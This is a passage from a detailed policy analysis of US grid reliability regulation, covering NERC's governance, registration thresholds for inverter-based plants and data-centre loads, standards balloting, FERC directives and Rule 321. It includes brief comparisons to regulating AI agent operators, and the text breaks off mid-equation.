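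These examples are not equally strong evidence. The Michigan case shows that a company can profit from a technical certification, because NERC checked whether the new operator had the right tools and staff and did not consider who would pay. Macey and colleagues do not think NERC was trying to help coal. The Mystic payment shows how much money a reliability finding can be worth, but the plant may well have been needed. The figures for local lines cover projects built for any reason, so they don't show how many were built because of a NERC standard. On this point, Macey and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is circumstantial and that they can't prove manipulation.

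Macey and colleagues make a similar complaint about NERC's reports on whether regions will have enough power. Regional Entities supply most of the data, choose their own forecasting methods and often draft the section about their own region. When NERC reports that the Southeast has sufficient capacity, it is largely repeating the assessment of the Regional Entity there, which they describe as made up entirely of large utilities. NERC's procedures confirm that it relies on regional data, but they also provide for two peer reviewers for each area and a further committee review. The idea that utilities skew the numbers in their own favour is again an inference.

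### Effects on wind, solar and batteries

The best-supported part of the critique is that NERC has been slow to adapt to new equipment. Wind turbines, solar panels and batteries mostly connect to the grid through inverters, electronic devices that behave differently from a large spinning generator. NERC knew this was a problem, and it set up a task force and published incident reports, technical papers and a strategy. But in November 2022 FERC found that these efforts "have not successfully addressed the most common reliability issues" with such equipment. It proposed directing NERC to plan new standards on data sharing, planning studies, performance and the checking of computer models. The finding is strong evidence of delay because FERC supervises NERC, but it doesn't establish the motive.

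Macey and colleagues also object to NERC's preference for large plants that can store fuel on site or have guaranteed gas deliveries. One example is the reserve margin, the spare generating capacity a region should have above expected demand. If a region has not chosen its own figure, NERC uses 15% as a reference for systems that run mainly on fuel-burning plants. This margin covers occasional breakdowns fairly well, but it is much less useful when severe cold disables many gas plants at once, and it does not measure how quickly a region can raise output as the sun sets. Transmission lines to places with different weather may then help more than another local plant.

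NERC's views influence decisions that it has no power to make. In 2017 the Department of Energy proposed guaranteed cost recovery for coal and nuclear plants, and a supporting staff report mentioned NERC documents 161 times. FERC declined to adopt the proposal. The episode also complicates the argument for public control, because a public body can favour incumbents too. The proposal came from a government department, and Macey and colleagues regard it as a politically motivated attempt to support coal.

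### A public reliability office

Macey and colleagues propose remedies ranging from changes in NERC's voting rules to a new federal regime. The mildest would give public representatives perhaps a third of the board seats, redraw the voting segments so that incumbents have fewer votes, and have an independent committee review NERC's performance. FERC could press for these governance changes by threatening to withdraw NERC's certification. Macey and colleagues acknowledge that public seats have limits. FINRA's rules require a majority of public members on its board, but critics say that people with strong industry ties dominate it anyway. Macey and colleagues suggest having the public elect or appoint such members.

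A larger change would give the job of proposing standards to FERC's existing Office of Electric Reliability instead of NERC. The public would comment, and FERC would decide. NERC would become an adviser that could suggest, support or oppose standards but not control which ones were proposed. This would require a new statute. It might also bring more lawsuits and make NERC's members less willing to share what they know. Macey and colleagues accept those risks because they consider the present process already slow and burdened with procedure.

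Their most ambitious version would make FERC a "Reliability Fed", modelled on the Federal Reserve. FERC would take charge of standards, transmission planning and siting, and the adequacy of each region's power supply. This responds to a limit on NERC, which can't order anyone to build a power station or a transmission line. It would also take powers from the states, and most of the political difficulty comes from that rather than from whether a public or private body writes the standards.

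### What the replies establish

Technical knowledge is the best reason to keep the industry involved, and Macey and colleagues accept it. Utility engineers know how their equipment behaves, and FERC has had trouble paying enough to hire people like them. The disagreement is about whether engineers would share their knowledge if their companies had no vote. If they would contribute as advisers, a public office could use their expertise without giving their employers a veto. But the office would get worse advice if companies send their best people only because they have a vote. There is little evidence either way. Expertise is also a weaker argument for involving the industry when equipment is new, because the established utilities have less experience with it.

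The international argument is more concrete. Canadian provinces agreed to work with NERC but explicitly avoided any US federal authority over them. Macey and colleagues suggest revised memoranda under which provinces would harmonise their rules with FERC's while stating that it has no jurisdiction over them. That could work, since provinces already adopt the standards under their own laws. But they would still have to follow standards drafted by a foreign government's staff, and losing even one large province would matter because the grid crosses the border.

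FERC's supervision is the most disputed of the replies. Macey and colleagues describe "triple deference": courts defer to FERC, FERC gives due weight to NERC's technical expertise, and NERC presumes that regional proposals are reasonable. This somewhat overstates the deference. Under section 215, the regional presumption covers only proposals from a Regional Entity that spans a whole interconnection, which excludes most of the six. The section also bars FERC from deferring to NERC on how a standard affects competition, the matter on which incumbents are least trustworthy. But FERC can judge those effects for itself only if its staff can spot them in a technical requirement.

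First and Faugust judge FERC's record more favourably. They are FERC lawyers writing in a personal capacity, so they know its orders well but are hardly neutral. In their account, FERC has let NERC move from rigid rules towards more flexible, risk-based methods, while insisting on transparency, consistency between regions and a demonstrable benefit to reliability. FERC did more than rubber-stamp NERC's early proposals, approving 83 of the first 107 standards and holding back the other 24. It also pushed NERC to register more owners of wind and solar plants, which helped raise the number of regulated companies to over 1,800, from the usual 1,200–1,400.

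That record shows that NERC is supervised, but it doesn't rebut the charge that incumbents slow things down. If an agency repeatedly has to push NERC, that is also evidence that NERC would not have moved by itself. The grid's overall performance can't settle the matter either. Even Macey and colleagues credit NERC with avoiding all but a few major failures, but there is no comparable American grid with publicly drafted standards. Europe's network codes, which take effect as public law, offer a partial comparison.

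The evidence is stronger for a narrower reform than for replacing NERC. Documented delays and the Michigan case show that FERC sometimes needs to act faster and look harder at who benefits. The claim that utilities routinely shape standards to their advantage is still mostly an inference from who votes and who profits. If Congress gave FERC the power to amend a proposed standard, industry engineers could keep drafting standards but could no longer hold out for their own wording. The change would also remove the feature of section 215 that looks most vulnerable in court.

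## Deciding who must obey the rules

Section 215 covers all "users, owners and operators" of the bulk-power system. Read literally, that could include anyone who uses electricity. FERC's regulations require these users, owners and operators to register, a rule that Texas RE (2026), the Regional Entity for Texas, quoted in an August briefing on large electricity users. NERC narrows this requirement through registration criteria that FERC must approve.

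NERC registers companies by function. A company may be a generator owner, a transmission operator, a reliability coordinator or several of these, and it must obey only the standards for those functions. A traditional utility may hold half a dozen registrations, and a wind farm's owner only one or two. In 2015 FERC let NERC shorten the list of functions by no longer registering power traders, whose business posed little direct risk to the grid.

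### The 100-kilovolt line

Most of the criteria rest on the "bulk electric system", NERC's working definition of the equipment its standards cover. It includes transmission equipment at 100 kilovolts or more, and generators connected at that voltage if a single unit exceeds 20 megavolt-amperes (roughly the same as megawatts for this purpose) or the whole plant exceeds 75. Some equipment is included or excluded regardless of its voltage or size. For example, the definition excludes most lines that branch off the grid only to serve local customers, and includes the generators that operators would use to restart the system after a blackout.

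The fixed 100 kV threshold replaced regional judgement. The regional body in the Northeast used to test whether each facility mattered to the wider grid, which left out many lines above 100 kV. In 2010 FERC objected that regions were reaching inconsistent results that outsiders couldn't easily check. The present definition took effect in 2014.

Voltage is easy to check, but it is an imperfect guide to importance. In September 2011 the loss of one line in Arizona led to a blackout for about 2.7 million customers in Arizona, southern California and Mexico. Some of the diverted power overloaded transformers that fed a 92 kV network. Neighbouring operators had given that network too little attention, partly because its voltage was below the threshold for the rules.

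Anyone who wants to depart from the criteria has to justify it. An owner can ask NERC to exempt a particular piece of equipment by showing that the grid can run reliably without it, and a Regional Entity can ask to include equipment that falls below the threshold. A company that disputes its registration can go to a NERC panel, then to a committee of NERC's board and finally to FERC.

### Small plants that fail together

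In August 2016, a wildfire in southern California caused a fault on a 500 kV line, and about 1,200 MW of solar generation stopped almost at once, although the fire had not damaged the solar plants. Many inverters misread a brief distortion in the voltage as a dangerous fall in frequency and disconnected, while others stopped supplying current because the voltage was low. Similar events followed in California and Texas.

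The 75 MVA threshold was a poor fit for this problem. Suppose that n plants, each of capacity c, feel the same fault, and that a share s of their capacity disconnects. The grid loses:

L = n × c × s

Twenty 70 MW plants, each too small to have to register, would remove 1,120 MW from the grid if 80% of their capacity disconnected. That is about the output of a large nuclear reactor. This would be a common-mode failure, because the plants' inverters often have similar settings. Planners can prepare for it as they would for the loss of one large power station if they know how the small plants will behave.

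In November 2022, FERC criticised NERC's slow progress with inverters and ordered it to register more of the plants that use them. The order covered owners and operators of unregistered plants that connect to the bulk-power system and together have a material effect on it, even if no single plant does. NERC set the new threshold at 20 MVA for plants connected at 60 kV or more. FERC approved the threshold in 2024, with registration due by May 2026.

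Registration gave NERC someone to hold responsible, but it didn't change how an inverter responds to a fault. Plants above the old threshold had disconnected in these events too. The technical rules came under a separate 2023 order, FERC Order No. 901, which split the work into three tranches because there was so much of it. NERC filed the second tranche, with five proposed standards, on 4 November 2025 (FERC, 2026), more than nine years after the California fire.

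### The data centres in Virginia

On 10 July 2024, a fault on a 230 kV line in northern Virginia led to six faults in quick succession. About 1,500 MW of data-centre load left the grid almost at once, and frequency rose briefly to 60.047 Hz, according to POWER Magazine's account of NERC's incident review. The utilities had not disconnected the data centres. Data centres have backup power to protect their servers from voltage dips, and some of their control systems count the dips. After three dips within a minute, a typical counting system moves the site to its own supply until someone reconnects it by hand.

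A sudden loss of customers raises voltage as well as frequency. The Eastern Interconnection absorbed a 1,500 MW loss without much trouble, but the number of such sites is growing. NERC reviewed 26 events in Texas between January 2023 and September 2025 and found that cryptocurrency mines could also shed between 17% and 95% of their consumption within milliseconds of an ordinary fault.

NERC had no direct authority over these sites, because its standards applied to the companies that plan and run the grid. NERC treated load largely as an input to those companies' work, according to National Law Review's *Could Data Centers Become the Next NERC-Regulated Entities?* (2026). It set up a task force on large loads in August 2024 and in September 2025 issued a Level 2 alert, a set of recommendations to which registered companies must respond. According to MRO's *Responses Due This Week on NERC Alert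 Related to Large Load Interconnection*, the alert recommended that utilities study how large loads affect the whole system, require high-speed recorders at the sites and test new connections more thoroughly.

On 4 May 2026 NERC moved to Level 3, its most urgent alert, with seven "essential actions" on matters such as computer models, protection settings and monitoring. Companies had a week to acknowledge the alert and until 3 August to report on their progress. But Morgan Lewis' *NERC Alert Moves Data Centers from Emerging Risks to Planning Obligations* (2026) explains that the alert went only to companies already on the register, so NERC was asking utilities to account for their customers' equipment. The law firm Steptoe's *NERC Releases Proposed Registration Requirements for Computational Load Customers* reports that NERC's own working group had concluded that utilities could not deal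 with some of the most serious risks, and had recommended registering the customers themselves.

### From a voluntary timetable to a filing

NERC told FERC in March 2026 that it would propose standards and registration criteria for these customers by the end of the year. FERC's *Reliability Standard(s) Pertaining to Computational Load Integration* (2026), issued on 16 July, made that timetable compulsory because the commissioners wanted "greater certainty than provided by voluntary timelines". NERC had to file the first standards and the criteria by 31 December 2026, and a plan for further standards by 1 March 2027. FERC left NERC to set the size threshold and quoted its proposed definition of computational load, which is power demand from information technology equipment such as servers, storage and networking hardware.

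Six days later, about 3,800 MW of load disconnected from the grid in northern Virginia, roughly two and a half times the 2024 loss. PJM, the regional grid operator, called it the largest such event in its history (Howland (2026), in *PJM eyes data center, crypto reliability requirements*). McLaughlin (2026), in *Massive disconnect of power roiled largest US electric grid*, reported that sensors detected voltage disturbances as far away as Chicago.

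NERC first proposed in April to register sites of 20 MW or more, close to the new threshold for solar and wind. A site that size needed only 1 MW of computing to qualify, so as written the proposal could have covered a factory with a server room. In August, after receiving comments, NERC raised the threshold to 50 MW and limited registration to sites that "primarily" contain information technology infrastructure. It also created separate registration categories for a site's owner and its operator, which may be different companies (NERC, 2026).

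| Who has to register or comply | Size | Connection voltage | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wind and solar plants, older rule | Over 75 MVA | 100 kV or more | In force |
| Smaller plants with inverters | 20 MVA or more | 60 kV or more | Registration due by May 2026 |
| Computational loads, April proposal | 20 MW or more, with at least 1 MW of computing | 60 kV or more | Replaced in August |
| Computational loads, August proposal | 50 MW or more, mainly computing | 100 kV or more | Before FERC |
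| Any large load under the Texas grid operator's rule | 75 MW or more | No minimum | In force in Texas |

Brinckman (2026), in *NERC Computational Load Standards*, gives the figures behind the new threshold. NERC expects 79,502 MW of data-centre load by the end of 2027 from existing sites and those under way. A threshold of 50 MW at 100 kV would capture 68,228 MW of that, or 86%, while a 75 MW threshold would capture 80%. The difference is 4,268 MW, more than the grid lost on 22 July. The totals depend partly on a commercial database and on construction plans, so the percentages could change.

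The three proposed standards mostly adapt duties that utilities and generators already have. Owners and operators would supply data for connection studies and computer models, exchange information with grid operators, coordinate their protection settings and record disturbances. NERC deliberately left technical specifics out of this first phase. The three standards do not cover how the sites must perform during a disturbance, so they would not by themselves have kept the Virginia data centres connected. A standard on that is due in 2027.

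The package had passed its final industry ballot by 15 October 2026 (Walton 2026, *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*). It then needed approval from NERC's board and from FERC. NERC had planned a board vote for early December but filed with FERC in November (Patel 2026, *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*). At the start of December, the requirements were still proposals. In August, Brinckman had estimated that FERC would approve them in the first quarter of 2027.

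PJM is trying to close the performance gap sooner in its own region. In November it asked FERC to approve ride-through rules, which require equipment to stay connected through a brief disturbance. The Vanguard USA's *PJM Files Fast Energization Plan for Large Loads at FERC* quotes PJM as saying the rules are meant to prevent a repeat of what happened in July.

### Why data centres and not steelworks

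NERC's new register would include a data centre that draws 50 MW but not a steelworks that draws the same amount. Texas set the same 75 MW threshold for computing and other industries. But when the state's grid operator, ERCOT, proposed ride-through rules for large computational loads alone, the Texas Blockchain Council and a group of industrial consumers questioned whether it had any authority to impose reliability requirements on customers. The council and two energy companies, Vistra and Intersect, also argued that the rules would apply retroactively. ERCOT rejected both objections in its *NOGRR Comments* (2026).

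The objection about authority is weaker at the federal level, because Congress included "users" in section 215. It is stronger for a customer on a low-voltage line, because the law excludes local distribution. The 100 kV minimum therefore helps NERC stay within its legal authority and also keeps the register short.

NERC and FERC answer the complaint about unequal treatment by pointing to how computing equipment behaves. Laura Swett, FERC's chairman, said that computing loads "have the potential to change their demand almost instantly". They also cluster in places such as northern Virginia, where one fault can reach many sites with similar backup systems. That is a good reason to start with data centres. It is less clear that other industries should be exempt, because NERC's incident reviews examined computing loads without comparing them with factories of the same size.

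The computing industry could also complain that it had few votes, since electricity users made up a tiny part of NERC's ballot body in 2023. If that had not changed much by October 2026, other companies largely decided what data centres should do. This weakness, which wind and solar companies also faced, doesn't make the standards wrong.

### Size or combined effect

A size threshold tells a company in advance whether it has to comply, and an inspector can check it in minutes. But it leads to two kinds of error. A 60 MW data centre with well-designed backup power, far from any other, would have to register even though it poses little risk. Ten 45 MW sites on the same part of the grid would be exempt, although they could drop 450 MW together. By NERC's figures, the proposed rule would leave out about 11,300 MW of data-centre load, three times the July loss. Those sites are spread across many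 areas and would not all fail at once, but their total load is still large enough to matter.

Fixed thresholds also give companies a reason to build just below them. Under NERC's wording, all the connections at a "single location" count together, so an owner can't avoid the rules by feeding one building from two lines. The owner could still build two 49 MW sites a few miles apart, and there will probably be disputes about where one campus ends and another begins.

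A test of combined effect would address the danger directly, but it is much harder to apply. Someone has to model how neighbouring sites would respond to the same fault, and much of the data comes from companies that have no duty to supply it until they are registered. A site's status could also change because a competitor built nearby. FERC already found the results of the old Northeastern test inconsistent, even though that test judged facilities individually, and a test that also depended on neighbouring sites would give companies more to dispute.

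The size of individual loads also matters. NERC's working group warned that several 100 MW loads may have less impact than one 500 MW load, so total megawatts are only a rough measure of risk.

NERC has combined the two methods. It sets a simple numerical threshold based on the combined effect of a whole class of equipment, then applies that threshold to each site. This seems the best available choice, provided that NERC revises the threshold as the equipment changes. A lower threshold in crowded areas would catch more of the dangerous clusters, but it would complicate the rule.

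A register of AI agent operators would face the same problem. A threshold based on how many agents each company runs would miss many small operators whose agents all use one model and make the same mistake. Copying the wording of section 215 would create another gap. The section covers only users, owners and operators of the bulk-power system, so NERC can't register the manufacturers of inverters and backup power systems, even though their default settings help explain why so many sites disconnect together. A law that covered only the users, owners and operators of agents could also miss the developer of the model.

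## Writing and changing mandatory standards

FERC has approved more than 100 mandatory standards. The industry drafts and votes on them, while FERC can order changes but can't write the text itself. Most complaints about NERC's slowness stem from that division of labour.

### From request to ballot

Anyone can propose a standard by filing a Standard Authorization Request. NERC's *Potential Options for Transforming the Reliability Standards Development Framework* (2025) describes how these requests are handled. A request for a new or heavily revised standard should come with a technical justification that covers benefits and costs, the engineering basis and any alternatives. The Standards Committee, an industry body, can accept the request, send it back, reject it or wait for more evidence. An accepted request goes out for 30 days of public comment, so the industry debates whether to write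 a standard before anyone drafts it. A drafting team then revises the request and asks the committee for permission to start writing the standard.

The team posts its draft for comment, usually for 45 days the first time, and a ballot follows. Members vote in the ten industry segments described earlier. Under NERC's Standard Processes Manual, the approval rate is:

A = Σ(wᵢ × yᵢ) / Σwᵢ

Here yᵢ is the share of yes votes among the yes and no votes in segment i, and wᵢ is the segment's weight, which is 1 or, in small segments, a tenth per voter. If 100 transmission owners split evenly, they add 0.5 to the numerator, while three government bodies that all vote yes add 0.3. A draft normally needs two-thirds to pass. If it fails, the team revises it and submits it for another vote. A draft that passes goes to NERC's board and then to FERC.

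### The parts of a standard

Version 4 of EOP-004, the standard on reporting disturbances and other events, has only two requirements: to keep a reporting plan and to send the reports.

| Part | Content in EOP-004-4 | Function |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Improve reliability by making companies report events | Explains the aim but creates no duty |
| Who is bound | Reliability coordinators, balancing authorities, owners and operators of transmission and generation, and distribution providers | Ties the standard to the functions on NERC's register |
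| Requirement | Have a reporting plan, and report listed events within 24 hours or by the end of the next business day, whichever is later | Creates the duty a company can break |
| Measure | A dated plan, and records of the reports the company sent | Tells the company what evidence will show compliance |
| Violation risk factor | "Lower" for the plan, "medium" for the reports | Rates the harm that breaking the requirement could do to the grid |
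| Violation severity level | Rises as a report gets later, up to "severe" | Rates how far the company fell short |

Each requirement has a single risk factor that applies to every company, while the severity level depends on what a particular company did. A company that files a report a few hours late and one that never files it violate the same requirement, with the same risk factor but different severity levels.

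Much of the standard's substance is in an attachment that lists the events that must be reported. One entry covers the loss of 2,000 MW of generation within a minute in the Eastern or Western Interconnection. That threshold suits large conventional power stations. A loss of solar generation like the one during the 2016 California wildfire would fall well short of it, so NERC would have to rely on voluntary reports, which take much longer to arrive.

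The repair has been slow. NERC's *Board of Trustees Mid-year Meeting* (2026) traces it to a November 2020 report on further solar losses. The Standards Committee opened a project in May 2023 to add a separate reporting threshold for plants with inverters. The draft got only 32.34% approval in its first ballot, which closed that September. The team revised it, held another round of comments in early 2024, revised it again and put it to another vote. The new version, EOP-004-5, reached the board's agenda for adoption in June 2026, more than five years after the report and three years after the project began, and still needed FERC's approval. The standard covers only the reporting of failures and doesn't require anyone to change how a solar plant behaves.

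### What FERC may do with a standard

Order No. 672, the 2006 rule that put section 215 into effect, sets out what FERC looks for in a proposed standard. A standard should state clearly who must do what and how compliance will be judged. It must achieve its goal effectively, but it doesn't have to describe best practice. FERC warned NERC against compromises based on the "lowest common denominator", meaning the least effective practice in use. NERC may consider cost, but not to the point of lowering standards to that level.

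If FERC disapproves of any part of a standard, it has to remand the whole standard. First and Faugust give an example from 2020, when NERC proposed to drop two requirements from a standard on equipment ratings. FERC agreed with dropping one but found the case for dropping the other unconvincing, so it had to send back the entire revised standard.

Under section 215(d)(5), FERC can also order NERC to submit a new or modified standard on "a specific matter" without waiting for NERC to propose one. The statute doesn't mention deadlines for these directives, but FERC's own regulations allow it to set them. FERC has said that a deadline must be reasonable and allow for an open drafting process. It most recently set one for the computational-load standards. In a directive, FERC describes the problem and often suggests a solution, but NERC may choose a different one if it can show that its choice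 works at least as well.

The law requires FERC to give "due weight" to NERC's technical expertise on the content of a standard, but forbids it to defer on how the standard affects competition. *The Key to Electric Grid Reliability* (Klass, Macey and colleagues, 2024) describes this as a requirement to defer to NERC's technical standards. FERC reads it much more narrowly, holding that due weight creates no presumption in NERC's favour and that NERC has to justify each proposal. FERC said in 2010 that if NERC doesn't explain its technical reasoning, there is "nothing in the record for the Commission to give due weight to". FERC's reading fits the statute's wording better, because Congress used "defer" in the clause on competition and a weaker phrase for expertise.

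### Approve and direct

In 2007, FERC reviewed NERC's first 107 proposed standards, most of them adapted from the old voluntary rules. Many were vague or incomplete. FERC approved flawed standards and, in the same order, directed NERC to fix them, so they took effect while drafting teams worked on the next versions. If FERC had remanded them, no binding rules would have covered those subjects until NERC finished the rewrites.

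FERC approved 83 standards and ordered changes to 56 of them, in more than 330 directives. It held back the other 24 proposed standards but remanded none. One commenter objected that approving a standard while ordering changes to it was a conditional approval, which the statute doesn't provide for. FERC answered that it was taking "two independent actions", each of which Congress had authorised.

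FERC has usually approved standards and directed changes to them rather than remanding them. When it approved the first cybersecurity standards in 2008, it directed 106 modifications. By the end of March 2016, it had issued 819 directives in 76 orders. By 2025, according to First and Faugust, it had made only seven remands: three standards, three official interpretations and one definition. In one 2012 remand, FERC rejected wording that let planners cut off customers after a single equipment failure, because it considered the provision vague and unenforceable.

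FERC could object to a standard more easily by approving it and directing NERC to revise it than by remanding it, so the small number of remands doesn't mean that FERC was usually satisfied. This "approve and direct" approach gets a rule into force quickly, but companies have to comply with a text they know will change and adapt again when it does. The directives also created a great deal of work. Engineers complained that serving on drafting teams kept them from their regular jobs, and NERC's board spent much of its time deciding which directives to address first.

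NERC said in 2007 that it could develop most standards within 12 months and complicated ones within 15, but the average was 21.7 months. Three years after the 2007 order, NERC had responded to only about 15% of the directives in it.

### The 2010 dispute

Some of the delay came from the ballot, because voters could repeatedly reject a draft that carried out a FERC directive, even after it was revised. FERC pointed to one project that such voting had held up indefinitely. In March 2010 it ordered NERC to change its rules so that a ballot could no longer prevent NERC from complying with FERC's directives. On the same day FERC set deadlines for some overdue work and proposed to remand standards it considered inadequate.

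NERC and several trade associations asked FERC to reconsider the order. They argued that it would let FERC dictate the content of standards, undermine the open and balanced process Congress had required, and leave NERC no room to use its expertise. Some thought that NERC's only duty on receiving a directive was to consider it.

FERC refused, saying that it did not intend to write the text and that NERC had to respond but could still choose how to solve the problem. A company that thought a directive was wrong could ask for a rehearing and then go to court. FERC also pointed out that Congress had asked for openness and a balance of interests but had not prescribed NERC's particular ballot.

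FERC had the better legal argument. Its power to order a standard would have little effect if the companies bound by that standard could vote it down forever. But the industry's worry about content also had some basis. A drafting team that receives a detailed directive has a strong reason to adopt FERC's suggested answer, because it would have to justify any alternative. First and Faugust, who are FERC lawyers, acknowledge that the agency's guidance "necessarily drives potential solutions".

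NERC responded with Rule 321, which FERC approved in 2011. If the normal process doesn't produce a draft that answers a directive, NERC's board has three options:

- send the draft back to the Standards Committee with instructions;
- hold a technical conference and then a new ballot, in which 60% is enough;
- tell the Standards Committee or NERC's own staff to prepare a draft that complies.

The lower threshold of 60% helps only when a draft has narrowly failed, because opponents can still block a draft with just over 40% of the weighted vote. By the earlier calculation, utilities might influence up to 59% of that vote. A board facing a large and determined bloc would have to use its power to commission its own draft.

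### A quieter decade

FERC issued fewer directives after 2010, and by March 2016 NERC had dealt with 773 of the 819. The industry then argued for a "steady state", to give companies time to get used to the existing rules before new ones arrived.

Part of the work was removing requirements. In 2012, FERC invited NERC to identify any that were redundant or did little for reliability. NERC proposed retiring 34, many of them about paperwork, and FERC agreed. FERC also withdrew 41 of its own outstanding directives. A second review, which began in 2017, eventually removed another 70 requirements. Some of FERC's early demands had not been worth the effort, which is a reason to leave engineers some power to contest them.

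FERC still ordered new standards where it saw a serious gap, including standards on geomagnetic storms, physical attacks on substations and the security of suppliers. First and Faugust infer that FERC steps in when a threat is significant and NERC seems unlikely to deal with it in time, though FERC has not stated such a test in any order.

### PRC-029 and the first use of Rule 321

NERC's board did not use Rule 321 for 13 years, until problems with solar inverters arose. FERC's Order No. 901 of 2023 contained more than sixty directives about wind, solar and battery plants. One called for a ride-through standard, which NERC had to file by 4 November 2024. The draft, PRC-029-1, required these plants both to be able to stay connected through specified disturbances and to do so when one happened.

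The industry voted down the proposed standard several times. The main dispute was about older plants, some of which could not meet the requirement without new hardware. Their owners wanted an exemption because of the cost, and others disagreed about how broad it should be.

NERC already had permission to shorten the comment and ballot periods. NERC's *Project 2020-02 Modifications to PRC-024 (Generator Ride-through)* (2024) warned voters that the ballot closing on 12 August would be the last under the ordinary procedure, and that the board might then act. The draft did not reach consensus, and the board invoked Rule 321 that month. NERC's *Board Invokes Special Standards Authority for First Time* (2024) described the behaviour of these plants as a critical and rapidly growing risk.

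In September, NERC brought the parties together at a technical conference. The drafting team revised the text again, and NERC announced that the next ballot, which ran until 30 September, would be the last. This time the draft passed. NERC also held a poll on the risk factors and severity levels, but it was not binding, so the industry couldn't veto the ratings that help determine its penalties. The board adopted the standard without having to commission its own text, and NERC filed it on time.

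The final version exempts plants already in operation if they would have to replace hardware to comply. FERC (2025) proposed to approve the standard without narrowing that exemption, and to have NERC report twice on how many owners had claimed it and why. In July, FERC (2025) gave final approval to the standard and to a companion standard for conventional generators.

The deadline and the threat of board action probably helped, because opponents had more reason to settle once they could lose control of the text. The technical conference may also have helped by producing useful information. It is unclear how much the exemption reduced reliability. If few plants claim it, the voters corrected a rule that would have forced some owners to make very expensive replacements, but if many do, the voters weakened a standard meant to deal with equipment already on the grid.

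The board used Rule 321 again within months, for the cold-weather standards.

### Changing the process itself

NERC had revised its procedures in 2023, before either of these cases. It dropped a requirement to keep its process accredited by the American National Standards Institute, a private body that certifies how organisations write standards. A new Rule 322 let the board order a standard in extraordinary circumstances, even without a FERC directive. NERC also allowed shorter comment periods for later drafts, and let a drafting team skip the final confirming ballot once a draft had at least 85% approval.

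These changes saved only a little time, according to NERC, and one backfired. Advisers had wanted a lighter form of consultation to be automatic for requests that a technical committee had already examined. Stakeholders resisted, so NERC instead clarified the Standards Committee's power to choose which form to use. More of these requests then went through the slower procedure than before.

In February 2025, the board set up a task force to propose a larger overhaul. The task force found that requests often failed to explain the risk and that nobody ranked them consistently. Minor projects could therefore move ahead of urgent ones. It also found that NERC left most consensus-building to the comment and ballot stage, after a team had written its draft. The task force's July 2025 options included a group of experts that would sort requests twice a year, and a separate track for FERC directives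 and urgent board projects.

The board accepted the task force's final recommendations in February 2026. They include a new subcommittee to oversee the standards programme, and Mitchell (2026), in *NERC's MSPP Initiative Moves from Recommendation to Implementation*, reports that priorities will be set twice a year. Acceptance didn't itself change any rules. The board told NERC's staff to draft the amendments and put them out for comment, and the new version of the manual that governs drafting and voting needs its own industry ballot. Ten of the task force's members came from utilities, generators and grid operators, and the others were two NERC trustees and one non-voting member from FERC. Having a mostly industry group recommend the changes may make them easier to pass, but it is not an obvious way to remove the industry's veto.

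Speed would matter even more for a body that wrote rules for AI agents. Even with a deadline and emergency powers, PRC-029 took about a year from FERC's order to filing and most of another year to gain approval. AI companies replace their models faster than that. A rule tied to the behaviour of a particular model could be out of date before it took effect, so the binding text would have to state the required result and leave fast-changing technical values to a schedule that the body could update separately.

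### Whether FERC should hold the pen

Klass and colleagues want Congress to at least let FERC modify a proposed standard instead of sending it back. Their more ambitious proposal, like the public reliability office described earlier, would have FERC write the standards. They argue that NERC struggles to produce strict standards when these would be expensive for generators.

A power to amend standards would solve some problems. In the 2020 case, FERC could have settled the matter by accepting one deletion and refusing the other. In 2007, it could have corrected simple drafting faults itself and left the engineers more time for harder questions.

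A power to amend would let FERC change only standards that NERC has already filed. It would not have shortened the years that EOP-004-5 spent in drafting and balloting before FERC had anything to amend. A directive with a deadline, which FERC can already issue, is better suited to that kind of delay, but FERC has to be willing to use it. Klass and colleagues blame both FERC and NERC for acting slowly to protect equipment from cold weather, and a power to amend would not have fixed FERC's own hesitation.

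The engineers' case is strongest on questions like the PRC-029 exemption. Whether an old inverter needs new hardware or only new settings depends on the model, and the owners and manufacturers are the ones who know. They would also pay for the replacement, so their evidence needs checking. FERC asked for reports, which suggests that it didn't yet have the facts to write a narrower exemption, though it may simply have found the compromise acceptable. A mistake in an amendment would bind companies across the country at once.

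Recent figures give little support to the argument that a vote keeps engineers involved. NERC found that membership of its ballot body fell by 15% between 2017 and 2024, that four of the ten segments had never reached full weight, and that many registered companies did not take part. Some told NERC that they couldn't keep up with the volume of drafts. The veto is clearly not enough to keep people involved, though removing it might reduce participation further.

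Giving FERC a limited power to amend standards still looks better than giving it all the drafting. FERC could publish its proposed wording, take comments, and give NERC a short, fixed period to offer an equally effective alternative. Engineers could still point out FERC's technical mistakes, but they could no longer block a change by delaying it. Giving FERC all the drafting would put more of the industry's help and Canada's cooperation at risk, and PRC-029 suggests that the existing process can produce a usable standard when it has a firm deadline.

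## Stopping a failure from spreading

No set of standards can keep every line and generator working. The FERC staff's *Reliability Primer* acknowledges that Congress did not "outlaw" blackouts and that nobody can guarantee there won't be any. The grid therefore has several layers of defence. The early ones cost money but keep everyone supplied, while the later ones cut off some customers to keep the power on for the rest.

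| Layer | Who sets it in the United States | Who pays when it acts |
|---|---|---|
| N-1 operation | NERC standards set the test, and grid operators apply it | All customers, through dearer power |
| Reserves | NERC sets performance requirements, and balancing authorities arrange the reserves | All customers, through payments to plants on standby |
| Protective relays | The equipment's owner, within NERC's limits | The owner, and anyone who relied on the line |
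| Ride-through | NERC standards, which plant owners apply | The plant's owner, for suitable hardware and settings |
| Under-frequency load shedding (UFLS) | Planning coordinators design it, and mostly local distribution companies install it | The customers who lose power, usually without compensation |
| Planned islands | Planning coordinators and transmission owners | Customers in any island that is short of power |
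| Restart | Transmission operators write the plans, and reliability coordinators review them | All customers pay to keep restart plants ready, and those reconnected last wait longest |

A planning coordinator is a company that NERC registers to study how a region's grid would behave in future conditions.

### Margin and reserves

When the N-1 margin gets thin, operators can reroute power by switching equipment, or pay a plant on one side of a crowded line to produce less and a plant on the other side to produce more. German operators in 2006 had to try free measures before paid ones. They could cut off customers or give power stations direct orders only if those measures were not enough or time was too short. These rules appear in *Final Report System Disturbance on 4 November 2006*, by the Union for the Co-ordination of Transmission of Electricity (UCTE), then the association of continental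 Europe's grid operators.

Reserves cover a sudden loss of generation, and European operators classify them by speed. Primary reserve comes from generators whose controls raise output within seconds when frequency falls. Each operator's automatic controls then bring in secondary reserve between about 30 seconds and 15 minutes after the loss. Tertiary reserve comes mostly from generators that operators start or turn up by hand. North American operators have similar arrangements under other names.

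### How fast frequency falls

In the first instant after a loss, before any reserve responds, the remaining generators make up the shortfall from the energy in their heavy spinning rotors. The rotors slow down as they give up this energy, and frequency falls with them. The initial rate is:

df/dt = −(P_lost × f₀) / (2 × H × S)

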